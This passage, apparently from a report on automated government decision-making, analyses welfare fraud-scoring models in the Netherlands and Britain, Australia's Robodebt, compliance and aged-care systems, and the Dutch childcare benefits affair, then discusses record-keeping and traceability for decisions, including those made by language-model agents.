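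The register now lists Smart Check as out of use. Harry Bodaar, the city's policy adviser, answered "Niente, zero, nada" when asked in 2025 whether the city would use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Rotterdam and the student grants agency

Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for fraud risk from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, a project based on the released model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the model and the training data, so its journalists could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. The model appeared to discriminate by gender and by skill in Dutch, which can stand in for ethnicity. Çapkurt reports that it singled out young mothers and people who were not fluent in Dutch. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) adds that seeming shy to a social worker could also raise the score,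 and that recipients did not know whether or why the city had marked them as a risk.

A score audit like this shows who is more likely to face an investigation, but not how many of those people had done nothing wrong. To find that out, someone would have to check a random sample. The city could have arranged such checks at any time in those four years, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never even run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Cnaf, the French agency, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

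Rotterdam no longer uses the model. Since August 2022 the city has had an advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, whose first annual report lists a chairman and four academic experts. Outside advice can help the city choose better systems, but people affected by a future model would still need the city to test it and publish the results.

A risk profile used by the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows that a simple profile can discriminate too. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used the profile to decide whose living arrangements to check, based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' home. All three factors can be related to ethnicity. A student from a community where students often live with relatives near their parents could look suspicious while following the rules.

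Çapkurt reports that the profiling led to indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts some groups at a disadvantage. The government apologised in March 2024 and later decided to repay students whom the agency had penalised after these checks. Repayment is a much slower remedy than testing, and it can't undo the months students spent without the money.

### Britain's benefit advances

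Britain's DWP has published more about its model than Rotterdam did, and still uses it. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model rates these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer requests from different groups, and how likely staff were to refuse those requests once referred. DWP treats a referral as correct if staff then refused the request. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group.

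| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

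The model was much more likely to refer people aged 55–65, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it should for older claimants. DWP also noted that referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to face a check that ended in approval, which is a large disparity by the measure Amsterdam used.

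DWP rated the result for couples as "good" because both figures are below 1. This test is too weak, because both figures can be below 1 even when the model wrongly refers a larger share of requests from couples than from single claimants. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants, of which 40 are correct and 60 are wrong. The ratios then imply 83 referrals per 1,000 requests from couples, with about 8 correct and 75 wrong. DWP published the ratios rather than the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

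Some of DWP's safeguards are better than Amsterdam's. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, and does not tell them that a model made the referral. This reduces the risk that a score will bias the check, and it lets DWP look for fraud that the model missed. DWP found that the model's referrals were 2.9 times as likely to uncover fraud as a random sample.

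The assessment still treats a refusal as proof of fraud, so if an official wrongly refuses an honest person, the case counts as a success for the model. A proper check would have a second official independently review some refusals. DWP did measure delays. The median was one day for requests that the model referred and staff approved, and zero days for requests that no fraud control had referred. These medians do not show how long the longest delays were.

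The department was also able to test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Amnesty International argues that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP could partly solve this problem by surveying a random sample of the people the model refers, with enough follow-up to raise the response rate.

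DWP concluded that concern about discrimination was minimal, but promised to retrain the model. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP had not yet retrained it by April 2026. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP did not say whether this exceeded the model's cost. Its other controls, whose savings it reported separately, had prevented much more fraud. The small direct saving makes the disparities harder to justify, although a model may also deter fraud.

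In August 2026 the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the IMA was assured, based on classified information from DWP, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards were effective. But Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality either, and it still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often. Leaving out a variable therefore does not show how a model treats people. The IMA's assurance also does not explain the figure of 2.27, which DWP had promised to reduce.

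### Auditing an agency's controls

National and local auditors more often examine how agencies manage their models than what happens to the people the models select. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine met all its basic requirements. Failings among the other six included poor control over performance, missing checks for bias and weak protection against unauthorised access.

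An audit like this can cover many systems quickly and find problems that a bias test would miss, such as staff having access to files they shouldn't see. It does not estimate how often each system wrongly flags people. Amsterdam relied on the Court's framework when it developed Smart Check, but the first model was still biased.

Local auditors have since done similar work. Deventer's audit office had the non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit examine the city's systems, and the Gemeente Deventer's *Bestuurlijke reactie rekenkamerrapport AI* (2025) records criticism of their transparency, ethics and effectiveness. In 2023 Amsterdam's audit office argued that three of the city's systems, including one used to look for illegal subletting, profiled people, which the city denied. Çapkurt reports that the auditors suggested officials and suppliers avoided the word "profiling" because it sounded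 bad. Officials who do not think that a system profiles people have less reason to test whom it selects.

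## Official inquiries into systems that failed

Official inquiries tend to start after the public has learned of serious harm. Some can compel ministers and officials to hand over emails and legal advice, whereas auditors usually examine a system while an agency is running it and depend on that agency for access. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined four failures in unusual detail. The software in the three Australian cases applied fixed rules, and only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data.

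### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme Australia's welfare agency used from 2015 to 2019 to pursue supposed overpayments. Software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with tax office records. The tax records gave a total for a year or a period of employment, but Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight. When the agency had no fortnightly figures, the software divided the total by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned that average in each one.

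For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$13,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights and a total debt of A$2,600, although the person owes nothing.

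Averaging can also produce a false debt for someone who claims all year. Suppose a musician under the same rules receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, earns A$6,500 in one fortnight, declares it, and loses that fortnight's payment. Averaged over the year, the earnings are A$250 a fortnight, which would have cut each of the 26 payments by A$75, or A$1,950 in total. The software subtracts the A$500 the musician lost and calculates a debt of A$1,450. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people on benefits often don't have.

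Officials had used averages before, but they had examined files individually and could ask employers for pay records. Under the automated version, which began in 2016, the agency wrote to people and asked them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or had lost their payslips, the software applied the average and raised a debt without an official having to look at the file. Staff could still correct a debt if the person found the payslips, and the agency could still have asked the employer. News reports at the time said reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The scheme was fast largely because people now had to find the pay records themselves.

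Recipients were publicly complaining about errors by the end of 2016, and in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's fairness and clarity. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The agency carried on averaging and did not appeal against these rulings. An appeal would have produced a published decision at a higher level. The agency did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful.

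A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet left out this advice and that officials later misled the Ombudsman. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that the scheme had cost the government more than it saved.

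The software calculated averages correctly, so testing it against its specification would not have revealed the problem. The agency's mistake was to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and it kept doing so after tribunal members had pointed out the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* draws a similar lesson from a later complaint about protection visas. It urges agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when someone raises a serious question.

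Redress came in stages over several years. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had by then agreed to refund what it had collected, and the settlement added A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers later reopened the case because of evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among 433,000 people.

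Holding individuals to account has been harder. The Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The anti-corruption commission reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it was made.

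### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. A predictive model contributed to the fraud accusations, but it did not set the size of any debt, and some of the worst-treated parents came under suspicion in a different way. Many summaries nonetheless attribute the accusations to an algorithm.

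From 2013, the tax authority used the model to score applications for the risk of errors, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority used this input until October 2018, which the regulator judged unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who did the checks did not learn why an application had scored highly. Çapkurt's interviews suggest that some of them may then have looked harder for something to justify the score. The model therefore affected which parents were checked, and possibly how suspiciously officials treated them.

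The debts were so large because of the repayment rule. The state paid most of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, she would be entitled to 90% of €9,800, or €8,820, and would have to repay €180. The tax authority instead reclaimed the whole €9,000, 50 times as much. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

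After news reports in 2013 about a Bulgarian gang that had defrauded the Dutch benefits system, politicians pressed the tax authority to act against fraud, and it set up teams to investigate childminding agencies. In 2014 one team suspected an agency in Eindhoven, and officials stopped the benefits of almost 300 parents who used it before establishing that any particular parent had done something wrong. An advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later concluded that the authority had shown "institutional bias" in this case. The investigation began with suspicions about the agency, so the parents would have lost their benefits even without a risk model.

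Officials also made choices that neither the model nor the law required. They asked parents for more proof without telling them what was missing, took far too long to answer objections, and left documents out of the files they sent to court. They classified many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often with weak justification, and then refused them a normal payment plan. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

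The repayment rule seems to have caused more of the financial damage than the model did. If the model had ignored nationality, officials would probably have checked fewer parents with foreign passports, but a parent they did check could still have lost a whole year's benefit over €200. The model could still have discriminated under a proportionate repayment rule, but a wrongly selected parent would have faced an unfair check and perhaps a small bill. The model and the rule also made each other worse, because unfair selection does more harm when the consequences of a check are harsher.

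Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, fought the authority for years before the affair became widely known. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these parents in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, along with two members of parliament, uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

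The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and cancelled debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for compensation for losses beyond the standard sum. A flat payment spares parents from having to prove their losses in detail, which is sensible when the authority has lost or withheld much of the paperwork. However, a parent who lost a house has to go through a longer procedure to receive more than one who lost a few thousand euros.

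### A law that changed and software that didn't

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets out what happens when people on unemployment benefits miss appointments or fail to look for work. A largely automated system records these failures and can suspend, reduce or cancel a payment. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give officials more discretion over whether to cancel. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the agencies didn't update the software to allow for this discretion.

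Suppose an old rule required an agency to cancel a payment if a person had not met a requirement within a set time, and a new rule allows an official to decide whether to cancel it. A programmer can write the old rule as a single condition. Under the new rule, the software has to stop, pass the file to an official and wait for an answer. If a woman missed the deadline because she was in hospital, an official could take that into account and keep paying her, while software that checked only the deadline would cancel her payment on the day the time ran out.

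The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 were unlawful. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said that losing this income was likely to have "a profound, if not catastrophic impact" on the people affected. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that his investigators counted 964 cancellations. Other news reports give larger totals, including Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, which puts the number of job seekers at more than 1,000.

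The figure of 964 counts decisions that nobody had the legal power to make in that way. Everyone on the list was entitled to have an official consider their circumstances, even though an official might have cancelled some of the payments too. The figure therefore does not show how many people would have kept their benefits after such a review. To find out, the agencies would have to reopen the cases and ask each person what had happened, sometimes more than two years later.

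This kind of fault is hard for staff and claimants to notice because the system's behaviour doesn't change. The software kept cancelling payments as it had before the amendment, although doing so was now unlawful, so there were no strange results or unusual numbers of cancellations to notice. It would also have passed a test against its original specification. To find the fault, someone had to compare the code with the new wording of the law.

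Parliament had anticipated some of the risk. The law also required the head of the employment department to set up a "Digital Protections Framework", but the Ombudsman found that the department had not yet complied, so people whose payments the software was about to cancel did not have this protection.

The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the employment department, DEWR, accepted the recommendations that applied to it. It shares responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, which pays benefits. If one agency is responsible for the policy and another runs the software, it can be unclear which has to act when the law changes.

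An agency can also accept a recommendation without repairing the damage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) examined how four federal agencies compensate people for official mistakes. It found that they applied the law inflexibly, lacked an easy claims process, and failed to take the initiative in correcting large-scale errors. Agencies can be more active when software is at fault, because they can usually list everyone affected and pay them without waiting for claims.

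### Australia's aged care assessments

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home must first have an assessment. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about health, mobility and living conditions, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then places the person in one of several funding levels and sets their priority for receiving the money. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), says the tool uses a "rules-based algorithm", which makes it a rules engine in the sense used here.

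The result places a person at one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Being placed one level too high gives a person money that someone else may have needed more.

#### What assessors can and can't do

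Since 1 November 2025, assessors have not been able to replace the software's result with their own. The department had planned to let them. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors could override the tool in a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people, and that early official guidance promised the same power. The government removed the power before the new rules took effect. Officials told a Senate hearing that the government decided this while preparing the 2024–25 budget.

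The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes the hearing. An assessment can take up to three hours when someone has complex needs, and about 24% of assessments took place by telephone. Assessors can type notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them. If a man with dementia keeps leaving the gas on and none of the standard questions covers this, the assessor can write it down, but the note will not change his funding. The notes do help the assessor plan how to spend the money the software allots.

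Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who signs off the assessment served if that official couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, who managed home support at the health department, replied that the official decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person. That confirmation checks the data, but it doesn't help someone whose answers are all accurate and whose funding level is still wrong.

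The arrangement also makes it hard to assign blame. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of blaming assessors for bad results. The department is right that wrong answers produce wrong levels. But an assessor who has entered everything correctly and still disagrees with the result can't honestly change it, and may be tempted to exaggerate an answer until the software produces a more suitable level. Polish job counsellors did something similar when their list of standard answers did not include homelessness.

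#### The case for consistency

The department had reasons for limiting discretion. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs often got very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, between 20% and 25% of home care packages were at the highest of the old levels, but the share reached 60% in some areas. Recipients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, and Pugh cited this as a sign that some had been given more than they needed.

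These figures support the department's case but don't prove it. Some areas may have older and sicker populations, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between about 25% and 60%. Money can go unspent because people were given more than they need or because no local provider has a care worker available. Still, an older person shouldn't get less help because they happened to get a strict assessor, and a fixed rule can prevent that.

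A rule can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose two women each need level 5. Under the old system, one assessor might have put the first at level 3 and another the second at level 6. A rule that puts both at level 3 is consistent but gives both less than they need. The rule's results are also only as consistent as the answers it uses, and two assessors may score the same person differently, especially if one visits and the other telephones.

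A limited budget strengthens the department's argument. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors could raise levels freely and the budget stayed the same, people with sympathetic assessors would gain and others would wait longer. Requiring written reasons for every change, and having a second clinician review a sample, would reduce this risk while still helping people whose circumstances the questions don't capture.

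Whether overrides would reduce errors depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well assessors can tell when it is, and nobody has published figures for either. Departmental representatives could not tell the Senate how often assessors had challenged a result. The department could estimate both figures cheaply by having assessors record the level they would choose before they see the software's, then asking independent clinicians to review a random sample of the cases where the two levels differ and of those where they match.

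#### What the reviews show

People who disagree with their result can ask for a review. By the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests since November and finished 181 reviews, of which 24 led to a different decision. Liao reports that there had been 989 requests by early June 2026, and that the department had finalised 606 of them. There were 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25 under the old arrangements.

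| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The error rate depends on which decisions are counted. The department changed 13% of the decisions that people asked it to review, 22% of those whose reviews it had finalised, and 59% of those it either confirmed or changed. It completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the pace stayed the same, it may have completed about 117,000 in the seven months from November, and about 0.1% of those had led to a changed decision.

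None of these figures shows what share of people the tool put at the wrong level. People ask for a review when they think they have too little, so we can learn almost nothing from the figures about those who got too much. Many who got too little won't ask, perhaps because they are ill, grateful for any help, or unable to tell from the letter what went wrong. Some who do ask may have become frailer since the assessment, so a higher level on review would not mean that the first was wrong. A confirmed decision doesn't prove that the level was right either, particularly if the reviewer checked only whether the assessor had entered the answers correctly.

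The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Some people may have understood the decision better after a phone call, and others may have given up, gone into a nursing home or died. The department could ask a sample of them, or their families, why they withdrew. The rise in requests shows that far more people were unhappy enough to object, although publicity about the tool probably encouraged some of them.

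#### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), stressing that older people needed human oversight and an accessible way to challenge decisions. The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), his central finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

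One problem was that the public could not find an adequate explanation of how the answers produced a funding level. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Unlike a true black box, a rules engine has rules that people can read, but only if they are allowed to see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

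He also found that the department had still not followed two recommendations that the Robodebt Royal Commission had made more than three years earlier. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

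As evidence of testing, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and said that the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25 had helped it adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, since testing the questions does not test the rule that turns answers into funding. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising an account in The Guardian, adds that the department held no meaningful consultation on the current model.

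Even trials of the final version would have needed the right comparison. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether the care they receive keeps them well. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had estimated how much support each pattern of answers implied. The article also warns that the tool combines 11 separate tests, whose errors compound. The errors could also partly cancel out if one test overstates a person's needs and another understates them. Only a trial could measure how often the errors change the level a person is assigned.

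The Ombudsman also found weak controls over the human part of the process. The department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. One family had complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. These findings undermine the argument for consistency, because a uniform rule produces uneven results if some of the people entering the answers lack the training to judge them.

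Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also said that the department had misunderstood important parts of the law it had helped to design, and that it might still not understand them.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or estimate how many people got a wrong one. An Ombudsman can establish that a department lacked evidence for its tool, explained it badly and left staff unable to correct it, but all of that could be true of a tool that is usually right. The report therefore does not prove that the algorithm underfunds most people, and the department should not take the missing error rate as reassurance.

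The report makes ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that the officials who sign off assessments can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The report also recommends a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, clearer explanations of how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits.

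#### The government's response

The government made several concessions before the report came out. In June it created a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. In July it announced that assessors could refer difficult cases to the department, though Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The arrangement lets assessors change the information in the system, but the algorithm still determines funding.

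On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the funding and priority rules, due to report in the first half of 2027. The department only "noted" the recommendation to let officials replace a decision, and pointed to its narrower arrangement for complex cases. Ministers Mark Butler and Sam Rae acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

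Each special route helps people whose problem the government already knows about. People with motor neurone disease now have such a route, but those with other fast-progressing illnesses may have to show that their circumstances are exceptional. A general power to override the tool would cover conditions that nobody thought to list, but it would also bring back some of the variation the tool was meant to remove.

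The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill in Parliament that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to be reassessed. In its interim report, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

### How control was lost

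Requiring a human "in the loop" would have had very different effects across these cases. In Robodebt, an official would have reviewed each debt, but an official who followed the agency's policy would have approved the income averaging. The Dutch authority already had people checking files. Some of them believed that the law left no room for mercy, and others had more freedom than they used. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, the law called for human judgement, but the software made decisions without it. An aged care assessor may spend three hours with a person and still be unable to act on what they learn.

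These failures need different remedies. The aged care assessors need a legal power that only legislation can give them. The officials who should have decided on cancelled benefits already had the power to decide, but needed software that passed them the files. An agency can guard against that failure by recording which section of law each automated step carries out, and checking the code whenever that section is amended. Better software would have done little for most of the Dutch parents, who needed a proportionate repayment rule and officials willing to apply it fairly.

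Governments can also lose control of a system by ignoring people who report that it is wrong, as happened with Robodebt. Tribunal members told the agency about the error more than two years before Robodebt ended. The Dutch tax authority's own lawyer advised it of its error in 2017. In both cases, people with the authority to act received the information, so a safeguard that only produced another warning might not have helped. A rule requiring agencies to pause a system after a set number of similar rulings, or explain publicly why it should continue, would at least have made inaction harder to hide.

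These lessons come from failed systems, and a feature that those systems share may be just as common in systems that work. Suppose a country has 100 automated systems, and officials can't override 80 of them. If eight of those 80 lead to an inquiry, and so do two of the other 20, the failure rate is 10% in both groups. An inquiry that examined only the ten failures would find that officials couldn't override eight of them, which could look like strong evidence against such designs because the inquiry couldn't compare the failure rates.

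Inquiries are good at explaining how a particular failure happened. The Robodebt Commission could trace what lawyers advised, what ministers read and who decided to continue. Experiments with officials or tests of a model's error rates would not have uncovered this. Such evidence is convincing about the case in question, but investigators who know the outcome may think a warning was clearer than it seemed at the time.

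Some failures are also more likely than others to lead to an inquiry. People who are billed for a debt they don't owe or who lose a payment know that something has happened, and they can complain, find a lawyer or speak to a journalist. People who never learn that they qualify for a benefit can't do this, and people who were paid too much have little reason to demand an investigation. The known failures therefore probably overrepresent wrongful debts and cancellations.

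This is the selective labels problem again, but applied to systems instead of claimants. An ombudsman could reduce it by also investigating a few systems picked at random from a public register, including some that nobody has complained about.

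## Records, reasons and impact assessments

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how an agency reached a particular decision and who was responsible. The Robodebt Commission could demand emails and legal advice to do this, but someone who has just lost a benefit can't. For her and the tribunal that hears her appeal, traceability depends on what the agency recorded at the time.

### The record of one refusal

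In this invented case, an agency refuses Maria's claim because her average wage over three months exceeds the limit of €2,000 a month. A risk score also sends her file to a reviewer, who confirms the refusal. She appeals and wins.

| Item | Entry in the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data and date | Wages from the tax database, copied on 4 March: December €2,540, January €1,850, February €1,790 | What facts did the agency rely on? |
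| Software and rule | Rules engine 4.2, rule 17: refuse if the three-month average exceeds €2,000 | Did the agency apply the law in force that day? |
| Result | Average €2,060, refuse | Does the result follow from the data and the rule? |
| Score and threshold | Risk model 2.1: score 0.71, threshold 0.60, send to reviewer | Why did a person look at this claim? |
| What the reviewer saw | Average wage, limit and score, but no payslips | Could the reviewer have spotted a mistake? |
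| What the reviewer did | Official 2231 confirmed the refusal after three minutes. Reason: "income above limit" | Who was responsible, and why did they agree? |
| Notice | Letter of 6 March with the average, the limit and the appeal deadline | Could Maria tell what to contest? |
| Appeal | Allowed on 9 June: €300 of December overtime counted twice, correct average €1,960 | Was the decision wrong, and what caused the mistake? |

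The mistake is visible only in the monthly figures. If the agency had stored only the average, the refusal would have looked correct, because €2,060 is over the limit.

The result can also depend on when the claim is run. If Maria's employer corrects the tax database in April, anyone who reruns the claim in June will get €1,960 and a grant, and may conclude that the software broke down in March or that the official ignored it. To avoid this, the agency has to keep a copy of the data it used, not just a link to a database that changes. It has to keep old versions of the rules for the same reason.

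Records can easily omit what the reviewer saw, but this information affects the remedy. If the payslips were on the screen and the official ignored them, the agency could retrain the official or allow more time per case. If the payslips weren't shown, the agency should add them to the screen.

A searchable record can also help people who never appealed. The agency could search for every claim in which the same payment appears twice and correct them all, which would be hard to do with a folder of scanned letters.

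### Reviewing the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that agencies should design the whole process, not only the model, so that outsiders can review it. They base this on English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was the best one. The official must consider all relevant factors, ignore irrelevant ones, get the facts right, and not hand the whole decision to somebody else.

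A court can often check these things without understanding how a model works. In Maria's case, it would need to know that the December figure was wrong and that the reviewer never saw the payslips, but not the weights in the risk model.

The record of one claim shows that the threshold was 0.60, but not who chose that number, what alternatives they rejected or how they tested it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records from four stages: commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. Explaining only the model would miss many problems, because they often begin with its purpose or with the assumptions people make when they use it. Robodebt's debts, for example, would still have been unlawful if the government had accurately explained the averaging formula behind them.

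They also stress that agencies should record what happens rather than rely on what their procedures require. For example, a manual that requires reviewers to open the payslips does not show that official 2231 opened Maria's.

Recording everything would be a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues say that information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. A video of each reviewer's screen would show exactly what they saw, but it would also archive intimate details about every claimant and might take an investigator days to watch. A list of the documents each reviewer opened would usually be enough. A badly chosen record can also mislead. If the agency logs the reviewer's click but not the contents of the screen, an investigator will probably blame the reviewer.

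### When a model takes several steps

An investigator who has the data and the right version of a rules engine can rerun Maria's claim and get the same result. This also works for most predictive models. A language model may give a different answer to the same question, and its supplier may replace it without changing its name. The agency therefore has to store the model's output, version, settings and instructions, along with the documents it received. A later explanation from the model doesn't fill a gap in the record, because it is new text that may have little to do with how the model produced the original output.

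Agents' decisions are also harder to check, because a mistake may have happened long before the decision. Suppose an agent reads Maria's form, fetches her tax record, notices that a payslip is missing, writes to ask for it, waits 14 days and refuses the claim because she has not replied. The last entry in the record, "refused: no reply", would be true. But if the agent had taken her address from an old file, a reviewer could discover this only if the record included a copy of the letter and the source of the address.

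Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of record "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through each inference, recommendation and action to the effects. It has a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another, because information can change in the handoff. One agent may report that a payslip seems to be missing, and the next may treat this as proof that Maria had no wages that month. The agency should also record who gave the agent permission to write to claimants or refuse claims.

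Small gaps in records add up when a case involves many steps. If an agency records each of eight steps 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will have a complete record of only 66% of cases.

### A log, an explanation and a public register

The table about Maria's claim is a log, an internal record an agency keeps of its decisions. An explanation is what the agency tells Maria about her own case. A public register lists and describes the systems an agency uses.

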